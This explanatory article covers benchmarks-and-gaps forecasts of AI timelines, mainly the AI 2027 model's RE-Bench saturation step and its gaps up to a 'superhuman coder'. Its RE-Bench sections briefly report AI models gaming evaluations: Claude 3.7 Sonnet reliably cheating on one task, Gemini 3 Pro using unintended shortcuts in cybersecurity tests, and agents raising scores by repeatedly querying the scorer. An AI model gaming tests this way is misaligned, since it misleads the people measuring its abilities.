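# Benchmarks-and-gaps models: forecasting AI timelines from a saturated benchmark plus time for what it does not measure

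## What is a benchmarks-and-gaps forecast?

A benchmarks-and-gaps forecast estimates when AI will be able to do some demanding kind of work, usually that of the engineers who build AI systems. The forecaster starts from a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and estimates when AI will reach the top of it. They then list the abilities that the real work requires but the benchmark does not test, and add time for AI to acquire them. The best-known example appeared in April 2025 as a supplement to *AI 2027*, a scenario of AI development up to 2030 by the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group.

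Saturation is the point at which AI reaches the score the forecaster has chosen as the benchmark's ceiling. After that, the benchmark measures little further progress, and a top score is weak evidence that AI has abilities the benchmark doesn't test. A gap is one of the abilities AI still lacks, and its size is how many months of AI progress it will take to acquire. The forecaster gives each gap a milestone, a description of performance that would show that AI had crossed it. In the 2025 model, the benchmark is RE-Bench, a set of AI research engineering tasks from METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do unaided. The gaps include working in very large codebases and pursuing goals too vague to check work against.

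Another gap is the length of a project, which can be measured with METR's time horizon. An AI's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a given success rate, counted in the working time of a skilled human, not the time the AI spends. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), which presents the April 2025 model, cites METR's finding that raising the required success rate from 50% to 80% shortens the horizon about fivefold. The forecast starts from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose 80% horizon was 15 minutes. It counts a one-month task as 160 hours of work and a one-year task as 2,000.

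In one line, the model is:

arrival date = saturation date + time to cross the gaps, shortened by AI's help with research

In an example with invented numbers, a forecaster expects AI to saturate a benchmark in January 2030 but still lack three abilities: handling long projects (6 months of progress), working in large codebases (4 months) and coping with vague goals (8 months). The gaps total 18 months at the pace of some reference year, so at that pace arrival would come in July 2031. The 2025 model used 2024 as its reference year, so its unit is the "2024-month", the progress the field made in a month at that year's pace. If AI tools have made the whole field one and a half times as fast by 2030, 18 of those months take only 12 on the calendar, and arrival moves up to January 2031. The real model has the pace change gradually while AI crosses the gaps.

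Forecasters add gaps because a benchmark's trend stops being useful once the benchmark saturates. In episode 50 of Daniel Filan's podcast AXRP (2026), Lifland said that Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, believed in 2024 that no existing benchmark had a trend that would run much past 2027, or perhaps even 2026, before saturating. Someone who accepts this and still expects human-level AI only in the 2040s must be putting a lot of weight on what benchmarks leave out. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* notes that people can have longer timelines without expecting scores to rise more slowly, because they think scores are a weaker proxy for what matters. Its example is the disagreement between Lifland and Mechanize, a company that builds training environments for AI agents, which is the kind of disagreement a benchmarks-and-gaps model quantifies.

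### Lifland's first version of the argument

Eli Lifland, a researcher at the AI Futures Project, laid out the argument on LessWrong, a web forum that hosts much of the debate about AI timelines. He is a superforecaster, someone with a record of unusually accurate predictions, and Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* ranks him first in the forecasting initiative run by RAND, the American policy research institute. The LessWrong discussion opened in December 2024, shortly after OpenAI announced its o3 model. A participant asked for the strongest arguments that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at nearly all intellectual work, was only a few years away, and complained that most people who believed this offered little beyond intuition.

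Lifland began by choosing an endpoint, which was AI that makes algorithmic progress go about five times faster than it would without any AI systems newer than those of 2024. Algorithmic progress is improvement in the methods for training and running AI. He thought that nearly full automation of research engineering, meaning implementing and monitoring experiments, would be enough to reach this endpoint if the AI also had at least the research taste of the median researcher at a leading company. Research taste is the ability to think of good experiments and choose between them.

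He then picked RE-Bench as the most relevant benchmark, though he said a sturdier version would use several. He gave it roughly a 50% chance of saturating by the end of 2025, based on the trend in scores and how benchmarks have usually progressed.

He listed four gaps between that point and the endpoint: tasks that take humans a long time, tasks with poor feedback, large codebases, and the need for AI to become much cheaper or faster than people. He added an allowance for gaps nobody had thought of, but did not put a separate number on each gap. He judged it "quite plausible" that AI would cross all of them within a few years of saturation, so by the end of 2028, and said that a significantly earlier date would not be crazy. The estimate was meant to start from the time needed at the 2024 pace of progress, then adjust for growth in computing power and for AI's own contribution to progress.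 Getting from the fivefold speed-up to AGI, on a demanding definition, might take another year or so.

Lifland called crossing the gaps the most important part of the argument and the one he was least sure of. Only some of the gaps had data on how fast AI was crossing them, so someone with strong intuitions in favour of long timelines could expect the rest to take many years, and the evidence would not come close to refuting them. He liked the argument partly because he expected the speed of crossing to become easier to observe as harder benchmarks arrived.

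Another participant objected that RE-Bench tasks are fairly straightforward engineering, so the argument depends on the unstated assumption that AGI needs no new paradigms or concepts. Lifland did not think he needed that assumption. He treated research as having a speed that automated engineers would multiply, whether or not the progress included new paradigms. He also thought that easier experiments should make paradigm shifts more frequent. He granted that the method is weaker if almost all the progress that matters comes from such shifts, because steady benchmark gains are then weaker evidence of how far there is to go.

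### The April 2025 model and its forecasters

The version published with *AI 2027* on 3 April 2025 gave every gap a milestone and a size. Lifland wrote it with Nikola Jurkovic, who was at Harvard and a part-time intern at METR, and with FutureSearch, a forecasting company. *Where the AI 2027 Report Gets It Wrong on Superintelligence Timelines* (Schwarz, Phillips and Liptay, 2025) lists FutureSearch's forecasters: Tom Liptay, its director of forecasting; Finn Hambly, who has a background in theoretical physics and AI alignment; Sergio Abriola, a mathematician with a strong record on the forecasting site Metaculus; and Tolga Bilge, a superforecaster who works on AI policy. FutureSearch's published figures pool three forecasters for the arrival date and two for the gap sizes, so the gap sizes come from four people, including Lifland and Jurkovic.

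In *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027*, Schwarz credits the AI Futures Project with the method and says that FutureSearch adopted it because it draws on data and splits the question into parts that a forecaster can estimate separately and add up. FutureSearch arrived at later dates than Lifland or Jurkovic. According to its *AI 2027 Update* (2026), Lifland, Jurkovic and Kokotajlo drifted towards its more cautious position during 2025, but Kokotajlo and Lifland moved back to earlier dates in the first quarter of 2026.

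The year in the scenario's title did not come from this model. Lifland told Filan that the story's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing, that the timelines forecast came late in the project, and that rewriting the story around a different year would have been a lot of work. He described the forecast mainly as an explanation of the team's reasoning, so an error in the model counts directly against that explanation and only indirectly against the choice of 2027.

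The endpoint had also changed since the LessWrong discussion, from an effect on research to an ability, the "superhuman coder". Under Lifland and Jurkovic's definition, the company that built the AI must be able to use 5% of its computing budget to run 30 times as many copies of the AI as it has human research engineers. Each copy must, on average, finish the coding tasks involved in AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer, including tasks in any human researcher's area of expertise. The AI need not write or "think" 30 times faster, as long as it finishes the tasks that much faster. The 5% is roughly the share of computing power that Lifland and Jurkovic expected companies to be using for automated research by then.

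For a company with 200 research engineers, this would mean 6,000 copies, each doing in one working day what takes the best engineer six weeks. The definition covers carrying out experiments, but not thinking of them or deciding which to run first. A superhuman coder therefore does not need the research taste of a median researcher at a leading company, though Lifland and Jurkovic guessed that the first one would have at least that much. As a separate question from the definition, they estimated how much it would speed up algorithmic progress. Jurkovic's median was 5.5 times as fast and Lifland's was 8.5, both above the fivefold mark of the earlier argument.

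The forecasters focus on coding because they expected it to be the first part of AI research that AI would take over completely. Lifland told Filan that once AI automates AI research, capabilities may improve very quickly, with each system helping to build a better one.

### Why not simply extend the trend?

*Timelines Forecast* also contains a simpler model, which extends METR's time-horizon trend until it reaches the horizon that a superhuman coder would need. This model has no list of gaps, so the required horizon has to account for everything that METR's tasks fail to test. Lifland thought that a superhuman coder would have to manage real projects that take the best human engineers about six months. He raised the requirement to ten years, with a range from one month to 1,200 years, to express it in terms of METR's tasks and human testers.

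He raised the requirement from six months to ten years mostly to allow for what the tasks leave out, especially work with poor feedback. Part of the increase reflects the testers, who were competent but not the best in the field and often did not know the code they were working on. Jurkovic thought a month and a half on METR's scale would be enough. The two requirements differ by a factor of about 80, or a little over six doublings. If the horizon doubles every four and a half months, their shared central estimate, this difference shifts the forecast by more than two years.

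Lifland wrote in May 2025, speaking only for himself, that he put significantly more weight on the benchmarks-and-gaps model because he found it useful to model the gaps explicitly instead of adjusting the required horizon for them. In the interview with Filan, he still listed people's wild disagreement about the required level of ability as one of the two big limitations of forecasting from time horizons, along with the difficulty of knowing how sharply the trend will bend upwards.

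Listing the gaps does more to clarify a forecast than to add evidence for it. One of the gaps in the model is the time horizon, which Lifland and Jurkovic sized from the same METR trend, so the two methods are far from independent. They also say that, apart from the time horizon and the gap for cost and speed, they estimated the gaps "much less rigorously". Splitting one large guess into several smaller ones doesn't teach a forecaster anything new about AI, but it does make disagreements easier to locate. For example, Schwarz could report that FutureSearch accepted the rough date of saturation and differed most from the AI Futures team on one gap, work without outside feedback.

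### Medians, intervals and lognormals

Forecasters in this field usually give a range with each estimate. Lifland estimated the gap in handling large codebases at "3 [0.5, 18]" months. The 3 is his median, meaning he thought the true value was equally likely to be higher or lower. The brackets give his 80% interval, so he thought there was a 10% chance that closing the gap would take less than half a month and a 10% chance that it would take more than 18 months.

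The interval extends 2.5 months below the median and 15 months above it because the model uses a lognormal distribution, as it does for nearly all its gaps. The logarithm of a lognormal quantity follows a bell curve, so the median is the same ratio from each bound. Here, the median of 3 months is six times the lower bound of 0.5, and the upper bound of 18 is six times the median. The median is therefore the geometric mean of the two bounds. A lognormal quantity also cannot fall below zero, which suits a model where each milestone is strictly harder than the one before.

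About one draw in fifteen from this distribution exceeds two years, and this long right-hand tail raises the average to about 8 months, compared with a median of 3. A computer simulation draws a size for every gap, adds up the sizes, and converts the total into calendar time. It repeats this thousands of times, and the spread of the results is the forecast.

These are within-model forecasts, which assume that no war, pandemic or other large catastrophe occurs and that neither governments nor the companies slow development. Each forecaster also gave an all-things-considered date that allows for such events and for flaws in the model. In April 2025, these adjustments made Lifland's median two years later, and Jurkovic's and FutureSearch's one year later.

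## When does the benchmark saturate, and how much does that date matter?

The date when AI saturates RE-Bench depends on what the benchmark contains and what score the forecasters count as saturation. RE-Bench dates from 2024 and consists of seven machine-learning research tasks. Each takes a human engineer several hours, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). Google DeepMind uses the benchmark as an early warning of AI that could automate its own research teams. One task, Optimize LLM Foundry, is to speed up a script that fine-tunes a language model (continues its training on new data). Another is to fine-tune GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to answer questions.

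A program scores each solution on a continuous scale with no pass mark. A score of 1 matches a human-written reference solution. In Optimize LLM Foundry, the original script takes 300 seconds to run and the reference solution takes 94. The tasks need little background knowledge or code. Lifland and Jurkovic estimated that saturating the benchmark typically means changing about 250 lines, in files that total about 500 lines.

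METR had skilled people attempt the tasks for up to eight hours. Their median score was 0.12 after two hours and 0.66 after eight, so they usually fell short of the reference solution even with the full time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the best AI score, about 0.6, when the forecast appeared in April 2025.

That looks close to a typical professional's day, but the AI's score was raised by "best-of-K" scoring, in which a model attempts a task K times and only the best attempt counts. FutureSearch's forecasters also pointed out that the agents in METR's experiments ran the scoring program 25 to 37 times an hour, compared with 3.4 times for human experts. A substantial part of the agents' scores came from tweaking the parameters they had started with, so an agent's 0.6 and a person's 0.66 are evidence of rather different skills.

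### The choice of five tasks and a score of 1.5

Lifland and Jurkovic used only five of the seven tasks because they did not trust the scores on the other two. A model can do well on Scaling Law Experiment by guessing luckily, and best-of-K scoring makes this more likely because only the best of many attempts counts. On Restricted MLM Architecture, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reliably cheated, and METR had not found a prompt that got it to attempt the task without cheating.

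They also had to decide what score would count as saturation, since RE-Bench has no maximum score. METR's paper estimates a range for the ceiling on each task. The midpoints of these ranges run from about 1.2 to 2.3 and average 1.67. Lifland and Jurkovic set the threshold lower, at 1.5, to make sure it was achievable.

The threshold is still demanding. The 1.67 average covers all seven tasks, including the two that the forecasters dropped. The midpoint is below 1.5 on four of the seven, and two tasks with ceilings of about 2.3 pull the average up. If these ceilings are right, an AI that reached the ceiling on the other five tasks would still need to score about 1.7 on each of those two to average 1.5 overall.

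A score of about 1.22 beats 90% of the eight-hour human attempts, and Lifland and Jurkovic estimated that 1.5 beats around 95%. They took 1.5 to be roughly what the best human would average with eight hours for each task. That average is a judgement about a hypothetical person, because luck and differences between tasks affect any single attempt.

The score must also meet conditions that the forecasters copied from a 2025 survey of AI forecasts. The AI must have no systematic advantage over the human testers, such as internet access that they lacked. Its computing must cost no more than the wages of a human who did the task equally well. The survey's rules allow best-of-K scoring on RE-Bench because the human testers could check their scores too. This is a generous reading of fairness, since the agents checked their scores much more often.

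### The fitted curve

Scores on many benchmarks follow a logistic curve, an S-shape that rises slowly, then steeply, and flattens as it approaches a ceiling. Its formula is:

score at time t = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

Here L is the ceiling, k is the steepness and t₀ is the date when the score reaches half the ceiling. Lifland and Jurkovic fitted this curve to the record scores on their five tasks over time, using best-of-K scoring and a budget of 16 hours per task. They set the lower bound at 0. The ceiling was unknown, so they drew it from a bell curve centred on 2.0, with a standard deviation of 0.25. The resulting curves reach 1.5 some time in 2026.

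The date depends on the ceiling because a logistic curve slows down as it approaches its ceiling. If S is the current score and L is the ceiling, the ratio S / (L − S) is the progress made divided by the progress left, and on a logistic curve it grows by the same factor every month. With a ceiling of 2.0, the ratio must rise sevenfold to take the score from 0.6 to the threshold of 1.5. With a ceiling of 1.67, the average from METR's table, it must rise sixteenfold, which takes about 40% longer on an equally steep curve. If the ceiling is 1.5 or lower, the curve never reaches the threshold.

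The forecasters gave no derivation for the mean of 2.0. Only about 9% of draws from their distribution fall below 1.67, and about 2% fall below 1.5, so the fit assumes from the start that AI will get well past the best human. They reported that moving the ceiling by 0.25 shifts the saturation date by around half a year, which they called a small effect. In December 2025 they added that this holds only within the range of ceilings they had considered.

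They also mentioned a separate forecast that RE-Bench scores would reach 1 in 2027, which they thought was probably too conservative because of the data behind it.

### The dates the simulation used

The simulation draws its saturation date from a lognormal distribution, not from the fitted curve. Each forecaster set the distribution's 80% interval by hand. Lifland and FutureSearch used September 2025 to January 2031, and Jurkovic used August 2025 to November 2026. The median falls nearly two years after the simulation starts for Lifland and FutureSearch, and about one year after for Jurkovic.

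The fitted interval runs from about early 2026 to early 2027, but there were good reasons not to use it directly. Its width comes only from uncertainty about the ceiling, and Lifland and Jurkovic warned that it did not represent their own uncertainty. Someone who doubts that scores will follow a logistic curve should have a wider range, and Lifland's is much wider.

The forecasters gave one specific reason for departing from the curve. METR had reported no new record in the first quarter of 2025, so they expected actual progress to be slightly slower than the fit. This would justify Lifland's median, which is later than the curve's. But Jurkovic's interval starts and ends several months before the curve's, so he must have had another reason for departing from it.

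In mid-2025, a computational physicist who had read the simulation's code published a long criticism of the model, much of it about this step. His first objection was that the result depends mostly on an assumed ceiling. When he fitted the ceiling along with the other parameters, it came out at about 0.5, close to the scores models had already reached. He did not believe this result, but used it to show that scores from the early part of a logistic curve are weak evidence of where the curve will flatten, and that the forecasters had tested only ceilings high enough for AI to reach 1.5.

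Lifland replied that it makes no sense to give weight to a ceiling of 0.5 when reference solutions already score 1.0 and there is reason to think much higher scores are possible. He accepted that the choice of ceiling was a guess, but preferred fitting with a guess to not fitting at all. The reference solutions do rule out 0.5, but his reply doesn't justify choosing 2.0 over 1.67, and that choice affects the date.

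The critic also complained that the fitted curve has no effect on the forecast. The code never refers to RE-Bench scores, but a reader who sees a fitted curve in the explanation of a model will assume that the model uses it. The critic first wrote that the forecasters had left the hand-set dates out of their write-up, then corrected himself because the dates appear in a table there. Lifland told him that the curve had informed the dates and agreed that the write-up should have made the adjustment clearer. But Lifland strongly favoured letting forecasters adjust a quantitative model's result by intuition.

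Both positions seem reasonable. Forecasters often know things that a curve fitted to a few points cannot include, such as a quarter with no new records. But an adjustment is easier to trust if the forecaster explains its size. The published reasoning explains only a small delay, but the adjustments stretch Lifland's upper bound by about four years and move Jurkovic's whole interval earlier.

### How much the date affects the forecast

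Moving the saturation date moves the arrival date by about the same amount. A very late saturation delays arrival by somewhat more, because it pushes the crossing of the remaining gaps into years of slower growth. From 2029, the simulation halves the growth rate of computing power.

The saturation date still explains little of the disagreement between forecasters. Lifland and FutureSearch used the same range for it, yet the model's median for a superhuman coder was 2028 with Lifland's estimates and 2032 with FutureSearch's. The difference comes from the later steps. Jurkovic's median saturation date is less than a year before Lifland's, which matters for a forecast of 2027 or 2028 but is small compared with the uncertainty in the gaps.

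Saturation also sets the starting point for the rest of the calculation. Lifland and Jurkovic pictured agents that would need substantial supervision on real eight-hour tasks but could sometimes work for hours with minimal human help. They guessed that these agents might make many AI researchers 50% more productive. Computing power would still limit how many experiments those researchers could run, so algorithmic progress might be only about 15% faster than in 2024. Jurkovic's range for that speed-up was 5% to 60%, and Lifland roughly agreed. These guesses set the initial pace at which AI crosses the gaps. The time horizon at saturation, also a guess, determines how far AI still has to go on long projects.

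The last guess is why the critic thought the model didn't need RE-Bench at all. METR's data already gave a current time horizon and a trend, so a forecast could start from those. Starting from a later saturation date means guessing the horizon and its growth rate at that date, and those guesses may not match the trend.

Lifland's hand-set saturation dates don't agree very well with the trend in time horizons. He assumed a median 80% horizon of about 2.5 hours at saturation, ten times the 15 minutes of early 2025. That is a little over three doublings, which would take about 15 months at four and a half months each and put saturation around the middle of 2026. His hand-set median is some months later. At his upper bound of January 2031, the horizon would have taken nearly six years to grow tenfold, doubling about every 21 months, whereas the slow end of the forecasters' interval for the doubling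 time was nine months.

The comparison is rough because the 2.5 hours is the working time of top experts, while METR's 15 minutes is that of less expert testers. Lifland still accepted the criticism. He said it was plausible that RE-Bench should not be in the model, and that it was partly left over from a version he built before METR published its time-horizon paper. His May 2025 revision changed how the model handled research effort, computing power and the shape of the horizon trend, but kept the saturation step.

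The list of gaps describes what AI will lack once it has saturated RE-Bench, whose small, well-specified tasks make that starting point fairly concrete. If the model dropped RE-Bench, the forecaster would instead have to describe the abilities of an AI with a given time horizon, which is harder because time horizon covers a broader and less uniform set of tasks.

### Scores in 2025 and 2026

Google has run RE-Bench on its Gemini models and published averages that come close to the threshold. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (February 2026) gives an average of 1.27 for Gemini 3.1 Pro in Deep Think mode, against 1.04 for Gemini 3 Pro, which Google assessed in November 2025. On Optimize LLM Foundry, Gemini 3.1 Pro cut the running time to 47 seconds, half that of the human reference solution.

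Both averages are below 1.5, and Google measured them differently from the forecasters. The method below comes from Google's November report, which the February card refers readers to for details.

| | Lifland and Jurkovic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks left out | Scaling Law Experiment; Restricted MLM Architecture | Finetune GPT-2 for QA; Scaffolding for Rust Codecontest |
| Running time per task | 16 hours, in the data for the fitted curve | 32 hours, as 16 attempts of two hours |
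| Score that counts | Best attempt | Best of 16 attempts, except on Scaling Law Experiment, where it is the average |
| Limit on resources | Cost of a human's wages for the same result | Running time |

Google left out two tasks because they need internet access, so only three tasks are in both sets, and Google's average includes both tasks the forecasters distrusted. The difference in tasks affects the trend in scores as well as their level. Google DeepMind found that Gemini 3 Pro did about as well as the earlier Gemini 2.5 models on most tasks but scored roughly twice as high on Scaling Law Experiment and Optimize LLM Foundry. An average over the forecasters' five tasks would therefore leave out part of that improvement. Google did address the problem of luck on Scaling Law Experiment by averaging all attempts instead of keeping the best.

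Cheating is harder to allow for. The forecasters dropped Restricted MLM Architecture because Claude 3.7 Sonnet's scores on it didn't reflect its ability to do the task. Google kept it, and the average alone doesn't show whether Gemini got its score on that task in the intended way. According to the same report, Gemini 3 Pro solved eleven of twelve hard challenges in Google's cybersecurity tests, but it did use an unintended shortcut on two of them. Google's experts read the transcripts and counted both as solved because they judged that the shortcuts made the challenges only slightly easier.

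The cost condition may matter most for the February score. In its cybersecurity tests of Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google DeepMind found that the model performed considerably worse with Deep Think than without it after accounting for the cost of running it. The company reported no such adjustment for RE-Bench, so we don't know whether 32 hours of Deep Think costs less than a skilled engineer's wages for the same result. We therefore can't tell from the score of 1.27 how close AI had come to saturation as the forecasters define it.

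With that caution, the scores can help judge the forecasts. Gemini 3 Pro scored above 1 in 2025, well before the 2027 forecast that Lifland and Jurkovic had thought too conservative. A ceiling of 0.5 was therefore far too low, although the critic never proposed it as a serious estimate. The average rose by 0.23 between November 2025 and February 2026, and another 0.23 would bring it to 1.5. Some of the rise may come from Deep Think, and progress should slow near the ceiling, but saturation in 2026, the fitted curve's estimate, still looks plausible.

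Google may have a newer figure than February's, since Google DeepMind's *Model cards* include newer systems such as Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 4 Argon. Jurkovic's interval, which ends in November 2026, is still possible on these numbers, but the end of Lifland's interval looks too late. If he had shortened his interval, his median date for a superhuman coder would have moved earlier, though probably only by months, because most of the time in his forecast comes after saturation.

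## What can an AI still lack after it saturates the benchmark?

Benchmark designers usually retire a saturated benchmark and build a harder one. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), a case study of the benchmark CORE-Bench, argues that this is a poor way to find out how well an AI agent does a real task. A benchmarks-and-gaps model instead keeps the saturated benchmark as its starting point.

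METR's paper on RE-Bench named four main differences between the benchmark and real AI research. Real projects last longer, involve more complicated code, provide less feedback and often depend on other projects under way at the same time. Lifland and Jurkovic made these their first four gaps, then added one for specialisation, one for cost and speed, and one for anything they had missed. Each gap's milestone keeps the earlier requirements and adds a new one.

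### Longer projects, larger codebases and vaguer goals

The first gap is the time horizon. To cross it, an AI must be able to complete a wide variety of AI research software projects that would each take a top expert about a month, succeeding 80% of the time at the same cost and speed as a human. Each project comes with clear instructions and unit tests, which are small programs that check whether the code does what it should. A project can require changing up to 10,000 lines of code, in files that total up to 20,000 lines. For example, an AI that had only just saturated RE-Bench could make an existing training script run faster, which takes an engineer a day. After crossing the gap, it could also write a complete program for launching and tracking experiments, given a detailed specification.

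The milestone's line counts come from scaling up RE-Bench. A working month is 20 times as long as an eight-hour day, and the forecasters' rough analysis of METR's tasks suggested that code size grows in proportion to task length. But multiplying RE-Bench's 250 changed lines and 500 lines of files by 20 gives 5,000 and 10,000, half the milestone's figures. The discrepancy affects where the first gap ends and the second begins, but not the endpoint.

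The second gap is engineering complexity. Its milestone involves changing more than 20,000 lines of code in files that total more than 500,000 lines, still with clear instructions and tests. That is twice as many changed lines as in the first gap's milestone, in 25 times as much code. An AI that had crossed only the first gap might write the experiment tracker from scratch but fail to change how a company's training system stores its data, because code in hundreds of files would rely on the old format.

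FutureSearch's forecasters doubted that line counts capture this difficulty. They weren't sure how much harder it is to write a project of a given length than to find and fix a bug in one by changing 1% of its lines. Schwarz added that his team had little confidence in extending a trend from smaller changes to a 20,000-line change in a large codebase, which they considered different in kind.

The forecasters also seem to have had codebases of different sizes in mind. The milestone specifies 500,000 lines, but FutureSearch refers to 100,000 when reasoning about it. Lifland uses 100,000 when reasoning about a later gap, and Jurkovic refers to "millions". Some of their disagreement about how long the gaps will take to close may therefore come from picturing different tasks.

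The third gap is feedback loops. The AI must do the same work without unit tests and with only a vague, high-level description of what the project should deliver. On RE-Bench, an AI speeding up a script can time every attempt and keep the changes that help. An AI that had crossed this gap could handle a request such as "make our training runs fail less often", which requires working out which failures matter, deciding what counts as fixed and noticing if the solution has caused a new problem.

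Lifland suspected that an AI able to do long, difficult projects with feedback would not find vague ones much harder, since many steps in a long project are also vague. He was unsure, because progress on easily checked benchmarks had repeatedly surprised him, while AI's effect on real work had been smaller than he expected. AI might be succeeding on those benchmarks largely by trying many things and seeing what works, which helps little when there is nothing to check against. He also wondered whether he was underestimating work that is hard to describe as "tasks".

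### From one project to the work of an AI company

The milestone for parallel projects requires an AI to work on separate projects in several codebases that have to fit together. Lifland and Jurkovic's example is a system for training models, one for running experiments and one for analysing data. An AI that could rebuild any one of these systems in isolation might still be unable to change the format in which the first saves its models and then update the other two without interrupting anyone's work.

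All the forecasters expected the gap for handling several projects to be small. Lifland thought that an AI able to do very long tasks in large codebases would already have most of the necessary skills, and FutureSearch's forecasters largely agreed. But handling several projects can also mean deciding which one needs attention. Second Thoughts' *A Project Is Not a Bundle of Tasks* quotes Nathan Lambert, who trains language models, on how this work has changed. Around the launch of ChatGPT, the later part of training had two or three well-separated stages. Now teams merge, reorder and split many versions of a model, and Lambert spends much of his time trying to predict the next bottleneck.

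The fifth gap is specialisation. An AI closes it when it can do the same work on the exact projects that leading AI companies pursue. Before then, it might build a good training system using publicly known methods but not know a company's unpublished ones, or why an odd-looking piece of the company's code has to stay. Jurkovic thought that fine-tuning a model for a company's internal tasks was not difficult, and that AI would probably be best at tasks relevant to AI research anyway.

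Second Thoughts gives a reason to expect more difficulty, based on its author's experience leading the engineering of Scalyr, a system for analysing the records that large web applications produce. Senior engineers there could read a month's reports of operational problems and spot a single change that would prevent a whole category of them, a skill they had learned over years of working on that system. If AI companies' systems also keep changing, fine-tuning a model once may not be enough, and the AI would need to keep learning on the job.

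To cross the gap for cost and speed, an AI must do the same kinds of tasks faster and more cheaply. An AI could have every other ability on the list and still not be a superhuman coder if it takes a month and costs an engineer's wages to finish a month-long project. It must finish that project in a little over five hours and be cheap enough to run in the numbers that the superhuman coder's definition requires.

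The last gap covers any other difficulties that would stop an AI with the six earlier abilities from being a superhuman coder. It therefore has no task of its own, and its milestone is the superhuman coder itself.

*Comments on AI 2027* objects that there is no particular reason to accept this list, and that it leaves out the ability to come up with new ideas or paradigms. Lifland replied that superhuman coding, as he defines it, doesn't seem to need this ability much, and that the ability may not lag far behind other skills. The objection is stronger against a forecast of AI that does research without people.

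### Why the times can be added

Each milestone includes the one before it, so an AI that reaches the parallel-projects milestone can also work from vague goals in a large codebase. Lifland and Jurkovic designed the list this way so that the time between neighbouring milestones could not be negative. The time from saturation to the superhuman coder is then the sum of the times between milestones.

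AI can learn several skills at once, so the size of each gap is the time still left after AI has crossed the earlier ones. Suppose AI makes progress on large codebases and vague goals in parallel, and learns to handle the first six months after saturation and the second nine months after saturation. The gaps are then six months and three months. A forecaster who estimated each skill separately, counting from saturation, would add six and nine and get 15 months, which is six too many.

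If aᵢ is the date when AI acquires the i-th ability, and combining abilities adds no difficulty of its own, then:

gap i = max(a₁, …, aᵢ) − max(a₁, …, aᵢ₋₁)

The first gap is measured from the saturation date, and adding all the gaps to that date gives the forecast date for the slowest ability to arrive. A participant in the discussion *Couldn’t the Amdahl’s Law argument work in the opposite direction* similarly described the *AI 2027* milestones as depending on the AI's weakest ability.

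The order of the list therefore affects the size of each gap but not the total, as long as the forecaster sizes each gap assuming that AI has already crossed the ones before it. If learning to handle vague goals takes far longer than everything else, nearly all the time belongs to the feedback gap, and the later gaps should be close to zero. *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, the computational physicist's article, makes the related point that any of the steps could be the main bottleneck.

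Combining abilities can also be harder than acquiring them separately. Someone who can fix a large codebase when tests show what is broken, and can plan a small project from a vague request, may still struggle with a vague request about a large codebase. The nested milestones allow for this because each one describes the whole combination of abilities. A forecaster who estimates each gap separately could overestimate the total by counting the same learning twice, or underestimate it by missing the difficulty of combining abilities.

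### Why the time horizon keeps growing

Once AI has crossed a gap, later milestones keep that gap's requirement at the same level. Lifland and Jurkovic made an exception for the time horizon because it measures difficulty in general. Making a project harder in almost any other way also makes it take longer. For example, a one-month project with tests and clear instructions takes longer if the engineer first has to find out what people want and write the tests. To keep it at a month, the forecaster would have to shrink the project at each step.

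Lifland and Jurkovic chose one month as the low end for difficult coding projects and guessed that crossing the later gaps would raise the time horizon to about six months. They did not add a separate allowance for this growth, so their estimates for the later gaps have to include it. Their summary makes this easy to miss because its engineering-complexity milestone still refers to tasks that take about a month.

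Second Thoughts disputes that six months is long enough. Its author contrasts two projects he worked on. Three people built the first version of the program that became Google Docs in about four months, solving problems as they came up and keeping the whole system in their heads. Scalyr took about 100 person-years. Halfway through, the company lost its largest customer and spent months working out a new strategy, then several years changing a complicated system in steps small enough for the team to manage. He says habits that worked on the first project would often have hindered the second, and concludes that AI will not have automated software engineering until it can lead 100-person-year projects.

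A reader who does language-model research replied that projects in his field usually last three or four months and rarely more than nine, which fits Lifland's figure much better. But a superhuman coder has to match all of a company's programmers combined. Some of them maintain systems that have grown for years, and the Scalyr example is more relevant to their work.

### Do the abilities arrive in this order?

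Early evidence supports the view that AI will manage long projects with good feedback before it manages vague ones. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) describes AI completing software tasks that would take people months or years, as long as it could easily check its own work. Anthropic's Claude, for example, wrote a C compiler, a program that turns C code into instructions a computer can run, with almost no help. In the essay's own tests, AI completed what looked like three to twelve months of useful work on two very large software projects, though the code was of low quality. When the tests moved to automating small AI safety research projects, the biggest obstacle was the AI's poor judgement, such as considering a result good when it wasn't.

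These examples don't show that AI had crossed the first gap. The author estimated the length of tasks that AI could complete with a 50% success rate, and he thought the length at 90% was much shorter. The milestone requires an 80% success rate on a wide variety of research software.

Redwood Research's explanation is that AI can write its own tests and keep improving its work against them, so a bad early decision rarely ruins the project. The essay divides tasks into those the AI can check itself, those only its developers can check (which they can still use in training), and those that are hard for anyone to check. The author thinks it matters far more to an AI whether it can check its own work than whether its developers can. Lifland and Jurkovic's feedback milestone removes the tests and the clear goal together, so a forecaster has to estimate the effect of losing both as one gap.

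The time horizon also overlaps with the gaps counted after it. In the LessWrong discussion of *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, one participant argued that AI succeeds at the longest tasks mainly because they are easy to split up and delegate. He expected less impressive results on work that would be hard to hand to a huge team of people who knew little about the project. On this view, some month-long projects are little more than many short ones, and a long time horizon measured on those projects is weak evidence of how AI would do on the others.

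Second Thoughts describes what is lost when a project doesn't split so neatly. An engineer who finishes one part of a large project also learns about the problem, the existing code and ways of testing it, and may eventually rethink the whole approach. If a separate agent does each part and then discards its memory, nobody learns these things. Several of the model's gaps would include some of this difficulty, because long projects, parallel projects and specialisation all depend on remembering and using lessons from earlier work.

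The cost and speed gap fits the order least well. Lifland and Jurkovic calculated that in early 2025 AI was already about five times as fast as people on METR's tasks, and perhaps five to ten times cheaper on average. They put the gap near the end because the first AI to do everything else might run at roughly human cost. Jurkovic thought this first AI might cost much more, but also found it plausible that it would be cheap from the start. In that case, most of the gap would have closed before AI reached it.

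### Working inside an organisation

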